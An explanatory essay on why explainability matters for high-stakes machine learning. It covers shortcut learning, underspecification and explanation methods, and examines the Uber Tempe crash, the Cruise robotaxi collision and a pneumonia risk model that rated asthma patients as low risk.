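# Why explainability matters for high-stakes AI: accuracy, trust and what a model has learned

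## What accuracy measures and what it leaves open

Explainability is the extent to which a person can find out what the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depended on, or how the system computed it. It is mostly a concern in machine learning, where a training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the rule that turns an input into an output. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable values, and the procedure changes those values until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Engineers call the result a model. Anyone with access can inspect a model's values, but if the model is large, they will learn little about the rule those values together produce.

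People mostly judge models by their results. Strictly, accuracy is the share of test cases a model gets right, but people also use the word loosely for any score on test data. Lives depend on some machine-learning systems, such as those that read medical scans or help drive cars. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The case for explainability in such uses rests largely on the claim that a model can get a high score and still have learned the wrong thing.

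### What a test score covers

Developers usually divide their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, the held-out test set, which it has not seen. Since both parts come from the same source, the test score is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right on further cases from that source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data of the same kind.

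Accuracy describes a model's performance only in aggregate. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will be right about nearly all patients. A model that always answers "healthy" is 98% accurate but misses every sick patient. Accuracy in testing also doesn't guarantee accuracy in use when there is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers tested the model and the data it receives in use. This can happen when scans come from another hospital or a different make of camera.

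A use is high-stakes when errors are serious and hard to reverse, and when the worst failures are so rare that tests seldom contain them. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a system that handles a million cases will fail this way about a hundred times. Even if a system passes a test of 1,000 cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, provided that the cases in use resemble those in the test.

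### Different rules with the same score

A test score measures how often a model's outputs are right on the inputs in the test sample. Many different rules would get the same score, because they give the same outputs on those inputs or are right equally often, but they give different outputs on other inputs. So nobody can tell from the score which rule the model has learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of this. The researchers trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, it dropped to random guessing, so it had been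 sorting the pictures by location. At least three rules would solve the original task, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). Testing a network on more pictures from the original source can't show which of these rules it learned.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the test data because of a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people wanted from the model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, gives the example of sorting pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is relevant if the task is to judge the bird's habitat but not if it is to judge the bird itself. The survey also distinguishes two sources of misleading correlations. Some reflect real patterns, such as waterbirds appearing over water more often than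 landbirds do, so even a perfect sample would contain them. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. Adding more data of the same kind will not remove either type of correlation.

A hypothetical test set for the bird task has 1,000 pictures. In 950 of them the background agrees with the label, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The background model uses only the background, while the object model uses the bird itself and makes random errors 5% of the time.

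| | All 1,000 test pictures | The 950 that agree | The 50 that disagree | 1,000 pictures with the agreement reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background model, number right | 950 (95%) | 950 | 0 | 50 (5%) |
| Object model, number right | about 950 (95%) | about 903 | about 47 | about 950 (95%) |

The two models give different answers on about 95 of the 1,000 pictures, but their accuracy scores don't show this because they make about the same number of errors. Comparing them on only the 50 pictures where the background doesn't match the label would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect that the background mattered and record it for every picture.

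The Waterbirds dataset is a real counterpart of this example. Its makers cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the training pictures of each type of bird have the matching background (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ordinary training on these pictures gives a mean accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The model evidently uses both the bird and the background, which is probably the more common situation in practice. A training method that uses background labels raises accuracy on the worst combination to 91.4% but lowers the mean to 93.5%. Someone choosing between the two models by mean accuracy would therefore pick the one that relies more on the background.

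### Underspecification

On Waterbirds, a model that uses the background as a shortcut scores higher on the test. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a task without this conflict between scoring well and using the right rule would still not be safe. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. One of those models may use the right rule, but if the process selects by score alone, the choice among them is arbitrary.

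The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 4.5% with the second. In their simulations, starting the fitting procedure from different values of D could produce predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

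The group then trained 50 copies of a large neural network, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated photographs. The size of the effect varied considerably with the type of change. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points when brightness was altered, and on photographs of objects in unusual settings it was about twice that of a comparable ordinary test.

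Two of their cases come from medicine. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance would not readily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in how well they performed on particular skin types. This evidence is weaker. The variation could be distinguished from sampling noise for only one of the four skin types they examined, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

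Newer systems still have this problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition system containing a two-billion-parameter language model six times, each with a different random seed. On held-out recordings from the training source, the six versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong. On another collection of recordings they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that scored best on the familiar recordings was the worst on the new ones. Accuracy for Black speakers, the group the system served worst in one test collection, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The study covers only one family of systems, in English, and more varied training data reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups but did not remove it. The study still demonstrates the four-step argument fairly directly,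 because a developer could not have told from the scores on familiar recordings which version to avoid.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, a remedy that doesn't require explaining the model. A stress test evaluates the model on inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. This works well when people know what to look for. The retina researchers could test an unfamiliar camera because they had already thought that the camera might matter. Explanation methods appeal partly because they might reveal a weakness that nobody had thought of.

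### What it means for a model to represent something

"The rule a model has learned" is a loose phrase, and researchers sometimes ask instead whether the model's internal states correspond to features of the world and whether the model uses those states to produce its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines both conditions precisely, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. In this example, w is the state of the real living room, z(w) is the internal state of the robot's network when the camera observes w, and φ(w) is a simplified description of w that gives the robot's position on a floor plan.

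The first condition is that some simple function g can recover the description from the internal state, so that g(z(w)) ≈ φ(w). The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. The second condition is that some aspect of the output, here the robot's motion, depends on the internal state through that description. If someone changes the part of z that encodes the position, the motion should change accordingly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two checks to rule out trivial cases. An equally simple function should not be able to read the description directly from the raw input, and the task should not require the description as its output.

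A 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues shows why both conditions matter. They trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. That alone would not have shown that the unit affected the predictions. They then fixed its value by hand, and the network wrote negative text at one setting and positive text at the other.

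On this definition, perfect accuracy does not imply a representation. A programmer could write a table that lists every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe with the resulting board. The table would never make a mistake, yet it would contain no model of the game in any useful sense. In the fuller sense, a world model is a set of representations that captures both the states of a domain and how one state leads to another, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deal only with the states. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and that the evidence is mixed. Some researchers look for a world model only in a network's outputs, as with a model that learned taxi routes in Manhattan. Networks that learned the board game Othello are an intermediate case, because they contain a readable representation of the board but still rely on brittle rules of thumb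 for some predictions.

### The families of explanation method

An explanation method is any procedure that shows a person what a model's output depended on or how the model computed it. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model did, rather than just sounding plausible.

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as a region of a picture, contributes to one output. Researchers used two of these methods, LIME and relevance propagation, to discover image classifiers that relied on snow or a copyright tag. Most attributions are post hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces them for a finished model, and the claim that they are faithful to the model needs its own evidence.

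Interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, don't need a separate procedure to explain them, because a person can read and check the model itself. It is less certain how readable they are in practice. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complain that researchers often call a class of models interpretable on the basis of "you'll know it when you see it".

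Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read a given fact from a model's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is the first condition for representation, but not that the model uses it.

Interventions address the second condition. A researcher changes an input or an internal state and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Radford and colleagues did this when they fixed the value of their unit.

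Stated reasons are a language model's written accounts of how it reached an answer. They are the easiest explanations to read, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they may not describe the computation that led to the answer.

*Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of the field, proposes that an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, but warns that complete explanations tend to be hard to understand. A test score does not let people anticipate behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so expecting an explanation to do this is a demanding test.

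Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this test on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The task was to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string failed on both counts. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data. The researchers then presented strings such as "())(", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong. Some networks went by the count and accepted these strings, while others went by the nesting and rejected them. A third group judged them by the first symbol alone. These networks cannot have used that rule on the held-out data, because it would have accepted half of the unacceptable strings.

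The researchers could often predict which networks would follow the nesting rule by examining their attention on ordinary data alone. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer gives some positions in its input more weight than others. Networks whose attention tracked the places where nesting broke down usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. Internal evidence can therefore provide information that the score lacks. However, when the researchers disabled the relevant components, they found that some had worked against the nesting rule. The effect that disabling a component had on ordinary strings was also a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. The setting was very favourable, because the networks were tiny and the researchers knew the candidate rules beforehand.

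### When a score is not enough, and for whom

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use so well that they trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that work without explanations include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. An error that causes a mid-air collision is about as serious as an error can be, so high stakes alone do not create the need for an explanation.

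Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, meaning that people cannot fully express what they want as a quantity to measure and optimise. This is different from uncertainty. A radar operator may be unsure where a missile is, but can state the uncertainty as a number and reason with it. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every form of unfairness that a lending model might pick up. Sometimes the written goal is only a stand-in for the real one, as when developers optimise a clinical system for cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. In such cases, a system can score perfectly on the written goal and still fall short of what people want. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that an explanation is one way to make the effects of this shortfall visible, because a person can compare the system's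 reasoning with the goal that nobody managed to write down. The argument seems sound, but it assumes that the explanation is faithful and that the person will notice the mismatch, and both assumptions need empirical testing.

The value of an explanation also depends on who is using it. Developers and auditors use explanations for debugging, to find out whether a model relies on the wrong thing before it causes harm. Even a rough hint can be useful to them, since a developer can check it against new test data and discard it if it proves false. A doctor with a patient, however, must decide whether to accept one particular output, often quickly, and usually cannot run further tests on the model. She needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. An explanation that makes her more willing to accept every output does not give her that, even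 if it once helped a developer find a fault.

Some philosophers doubt that trust requires explanations. According to computational reliabilism, people may trust a system if it is right often enough in the setting where they use it, and an odd-looking explanation matters only if it goes along with errors in practice. Vandenburgh disagrees. He argues that a model which is right for the wrong reasons leaves its users in a similar position to someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be correct. That person has a true belief and good grounds for it, but does not know the time, because the belief could so easily have been false. He also argues that people need knowledge before they can properly act on an output without further inquiry.

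For high-stakes uses, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because reliabilists also ask for reliability in actual use and accept that a good test score may not establish it. They can cite a model's long record in service if it has one. But when there is no such record and the failures that matter are too rare to appear in a test, finding out what the model relies on is one of the few sources of evidence about how it will behave.

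## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test an automated driving system, which was in control at the time. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, adopted its final report twenty months later. The report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software computed in the last six seconds before the impact.

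The sensors were working. They first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash. The software made mistakes in identifying her and predicting her path.

### From detection to a planned path

The driving system worked in stages. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects around the car. The software then tracked each object and labeled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", for unknown objects. The label determined the object's goal, meaning what something of that kind would normally do. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, a record of its earlier positions, to predict several possible paths. Finally, it planned the car's path and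 changed the plan if an object's predicted path crossed the car's.

Two rules in this design mattered in Tempe. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. The software also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

Suppose that successive readings put an object 3, 4 and 5 m from the kerb. Continuing that pattern would put it at 6 m next. But under the first rule, if the label changes at the third reading, the software can use only the 5 m position, which isn't enough to show a direction of travel.

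Investigators built a timeline of the crash from data and a sensor playback that Uber supplied. The timeline appears in the NTSB's final report and in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
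| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. Each time its label for the woman changed, it had no history of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted for more than one reading, the software had a little history, but it also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so it predicted that she would do the same. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was walking steadily towards its lane. At 1.5 seconds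 she was partly in that lane, and the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

According to the NTSB's final report, Uber's system could identify pedestrians, but it gave those away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, such as crossing mid-block. It might still predict a crossing path from a person's observed speed if it continually detected and classified them as a pedestrian. So the known gap was in predicting what pedestrians do. The report's description of the design doesn't support the common claim that the system could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks, although one sentence encourages that reading by attributing the failure to classify the victim as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. On the separate question of why the software took a woman with a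 bicycle for a vehicle, the NTSB notes only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

### Braking too late

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration. At 45 mph (about 20.1 m/s), a car braking at that limit from the first instant would stop in 20.1²/(2 × 7), or about 29 m. The system also limited how fast braking could increase, to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time the car would travel about 26 m and slow to about 15.2 m/s. It would then need another 16.5 m to stop, for a total of about 42 m. The NTSB gives the braking limits and the logged speeds, and the stopping distances are calculated from them.

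The logged speeds imply that the car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before it hit the woman, when the software first classified her as a bicycle. (Calculating from the distance the NTSB gives for an earlier moment puts it at 48 m.) If the software had predicted then that she would cross, the car could still have stopped within its own limits, with a few metres to spare. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

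If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed, the system did not brake at all for one second. During that second, it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, though the system did not alert her. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms from the developmental system might otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently without need. If the hazard remained after that second and braking within the limits could prevent the crash, the car would brake. If braking within the limits could not prevent it, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

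In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up probably mattered more than the delay. By the same arithmetic, if the car had braked from 1.2 seconds as hard as Uber's limits allowed, the impact speed would have been roughly 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been roughly 23 mph.

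### What the NTSB held responsible

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

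The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by having inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two operators per car to one. The other contributing factors were that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

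The NTSB treated the software mostly as a risk that Uber had failed to manage, rather than as the main cause of the crash. A system under development can be expected to make mistakes, and the NTSB criticized Uber for removing the protections against them. One of those protections was Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. It did so because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

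Automation complacency complicates trusting a system on its record. The NTSB points out that people are worse at detecting the failures of a system that rarely fails. A good record can therefore weaken the human supervision that developers rely on to catch the remaining errors.

### What the case is evidence for

The software faults that the NTSB identified were assumptions built in by the designers, rather than shortcuts that a model learned from its training data. The designers assumed that a newly labelled object has no history of movement, that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk has no goal and that hard braking should be delayed by one second. A learned fault may also have played a part, since the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, but the investigation did not establish why. Citing Tempe as a case of a model that learned the wrong thing therefore goes beyond the evidence.

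The case shows how a reassuring safety record can hide a fault. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times in a sideswipe. In one, the test car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator had swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. In the last two, passing pedestrians damaged stopped test cars. Someone reading this list would conclude that other drivers were the main danger. But a list of crashes reveals a fault only after the fault has caused a crash, and operators may have prevented other crashes by taking over in time.

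The danger was foreseeable. Operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Uber could have tested the software with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road.

Investigators could find the faults after the crash because the software had recorded a label, a predicted path and a plan at each moment, in terms that people can read. Readable intermediate results like these are a form of explanation. Unlike with most post hoc explanations, nobody had to establish separately that the labels and paths were faithful, because the planning stage took them as its input. They were incomplete, however, and the NTSB notes that path prediction relied on many factors besides those in the NTSB's table.

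Explanations of this kind also don't show how each stage of the system produced its output. The timeline gives the label "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds before impact, but not what in the lidar data led to that label. Finding that out would require a method that examines the classifier itself, such as attribution or an intervention on its input.

Somebody also has to look at the records. If a developer had replayed an earlier mid-block crossing with the labels and predicted paths displayed, it might have been obvious that the software lost an object's history when its label changed, provided the label changed during that crossing too. Uber regularly reviewed segments of video from the cars' cameras, but the fault isn't visible in video. The video shows the woman walking across the road, not how the software labelled her or predicted her path.

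### The repair and Uber's simulation

By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had changed each of the rules at fault. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, let the system brake hard even when that could only reduce the force of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

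Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when she was about 88 m away, and predicted that she would cross. The car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, although it resembles an intervention on the suspected causes. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it already knew about. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much each repair contributed. In particular, the new version labelled the pedestrian correctly from the start, and the rule about discarded history would have mattered much less with a stable label. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression,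 but by then its tests were limited to 25 mph.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A second collision involved a similar failure in a different part of the software. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She was seriously injured. Cruise said this was the first time in over five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian.

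The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the causes, and Cruise (2024) released its review with many passages blacked out. The review is independent in that outsiders carried it out, but Cruise hired them. Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise going through the logged perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, but Exponent states that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software.

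The software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian while she crossed the taxi's lane and walked in front of the Nissan. It predicted her path and the Nissan's and compared each with the taxi's, but it did not account for a possible collision between the two. After the Nissan hit her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It braked about 0.25 seconds before impact because something was in the road ahead, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

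The software then used tracking data from just before the collision to work out where on the car the impact had occurred. The lidar sensors involved had detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software concluded that she was at the side of the car. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the taxi set out to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map and the software did not accept the position. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped and reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time. The taxi stopped again only when the system registered that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

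The changing labels helped to cause the crash in Tempe. In the Cruise taxi's case, Exponent found that the intermittent labels did not affect what the car did after the collision, because its software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The software had the woman's position wrong. Checking how often the system recognised pedestrians would have missed this fault, since the system could treat her as a person and still drive on with her under the car.

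*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws harsher conclusions from the same material. Exponent suggests that the taxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided her, and the Nissan had hit her about 2.9 seconds before impact, so the taxi had roughly two seconds to react. Koopman's criticism seems right on this point, although Exponent may also be right that most human drivers would not have stopped in time. Koopman also argues that a car that has just lost track of a person a few feet away should not move again until someone has checked.

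Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the recall affected 950 vehicles, and Cruise said the defect made a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still. All 950 had the same fault, which millions of miles of driving had not revealed.

### Driving systems trained end to end

Both investigations relied on the software being divided into stages that passed readable results to one another. The stage of Cruise's system that predicted other road users' movements was already harder to read. Exponent describes it as an end-to-end deep-learning model, meaning that a single large neural network learned to predict paths directly from tracked objects. In Koopman's reconstruction, the taxi gained 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, because the model predicted that she would be out of the lane when it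 arrived. That prediction was correct, but a log of such a model's predictions does not show which features of the scene they were based on.

Some driving systems learn the entire task through this kind of training. One network takes in camera images or other sensor data and produces a planned path or the steering and braking commands. The car can brake for a pedestrian without the network first labeling the person as one, so there may be no label to log.

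Engineers can still record a system's inputs and outputs, and replay a scene with one thing changed. If they removed the bicycle from a crossing like the one in Tempe and the planned path changed, they would know the bicycle had mattered. This works on any system and doesn't require reading its internal states. But someone has to choose what to change, and the edited scene has to look realistic, or the network may be responding to flaws in the editing.

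A developer can also train the network to display the objects and lanes around the car as a second output. This display is weaker evidence than Uber's log, even if the two look alike, because Uber's planner received the logged label, whereas an end-to-end network may compute the display and the path from partly separate internal states. The network could then display a pedestrian in the right place but plan a path that doesn't take her into account. Probes have the same limitation. To find out whether the path depends on the pedestrian, developers would have to intervene on the internal states that encode her.

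Some systems produce a written reason along with the path, such as a sentence about slowing for a person in the road. Like a language model's stated reasons, it may be unfaithful even when it agrees with the path, because the network could write the sentence and plan to slow down through separate processes, with neither influencing the other. If the system writes the text after it has planned the path, the text cannot have affected that plan. If it writes the text first, the path may depend on the text, on the images directly or on both. An engineer can test this by keeping the images the same and replacing the sentence with one that describes an empty road. If the car still slows, the decision did not need the text. If the car no longer slows, the text does affect the path, but it may still leave out the cue that led the network to write it, such as another car's brake lights.

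Readable stages can also introduce faults. In Tempe, the division into stages that let investigators find the fault also helped to create it, because the system had to give a moving person one of four labels and lost her direction of travel whenever the label changed. An end-to-end network has no such rule and might well have braked for her. But if it had learned a similar habit from its training data, investigators would have had no record of changing labels to help them find it.

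## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Uber's designers had written the faulty rules that the NTSB found in its software, but models can also learn dangerous rules from data. In a medical project of the 1990s, models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the patients in the records, but a hospital that relied on it to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma at risk.

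The story comes mainly from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), written about two decades after the original project, which Rich Caruana had worked on.

### The task and the records

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to decide whether to admit the patient to hospital. Most patients at low risk can take antibiotics at home, which costs less and spares them hospital infections. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted a model that would predict each patient's risk of death to help doctors decide.

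*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 US hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood test results. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

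Overall accuracy was a poor measure for this task. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) showed this on the same records, using a program that learns if-then rules. Its most accurate set of rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it rated nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated low risk. A set that met this standard was only 44.6% accurate, because it rated many survivors as high risk.

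The 1997 comparison therefore used a different measure. For each model, the researchers took the patients with the lowest predicted risk and counted how many had died. Among the lowest-risk 30%, fewer than 1.5% had died, whichever model they used. At any share from 10% to 60%, the eight models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other.

The neural network had a clearer lead on a second set of records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) tested models that predicted death, severe complications and some kinds of admission to intensive care. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.863, compared with 0.774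 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

Caruana and his co-authors cite these two scores, rounded, to show how much accuracy the project gave up by not using the neural network. The comparison probably makes readable models look worse than they were. The if-then rules scored 0.851 on the same patients, not significantly below the network. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on half as many cases, and they suspected that their method of selecting its variables caused the later drop.

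### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program produced the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that a patient with asthma has a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana and colleagues, doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general, but their risk would have been much higher without hospital care.

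The models estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), the risk of death for asthma patients who receive the care doctors normally give them. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs to know P(death | asthma, care at home). The records from the 78 hospitals covered only admitted patients, so they contained no direct evidence about the risk of death with care at home.

Cooper and colleagues knew about this gap. In 1997, they stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is reasonable if the patient would have recovered anywhere, but it fails if the risk is low because of the hospital's care. They noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would settle the question but would be unethical.

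The second dataset included people treated at home, but this helped only partly. At the threshold that Cooper and colleagues examined in 2005, the neural network would have recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Doctors had admitted 132 of these patients to hospital, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

Testing on held-out records couldn't expose the fault, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care. The Waterbirds data included some birds on the wrong background, but the hospital records had no comparable group of asthma patients treated at home. Correcting the asthma rule would tend to lower a model's test score, because the rule was accurate for the test patients.

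Some of this account comes only from people who were involved. Neither of the two papers from the 1990s reports the asthma rule, and the 2015 paper gives no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how much the treatment helped them. But the pattern is well supported, because Caruana's group found it again in the records of the 14,199 patients.

### Why the project rejected the neural network

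The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network, although logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its weight for asthma was a single number, which they could see and change. They assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew of ways to repair it, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns unnoticed. For example, pregnant women might also receive unusually intensive care, and the network might then recommend sending them home.

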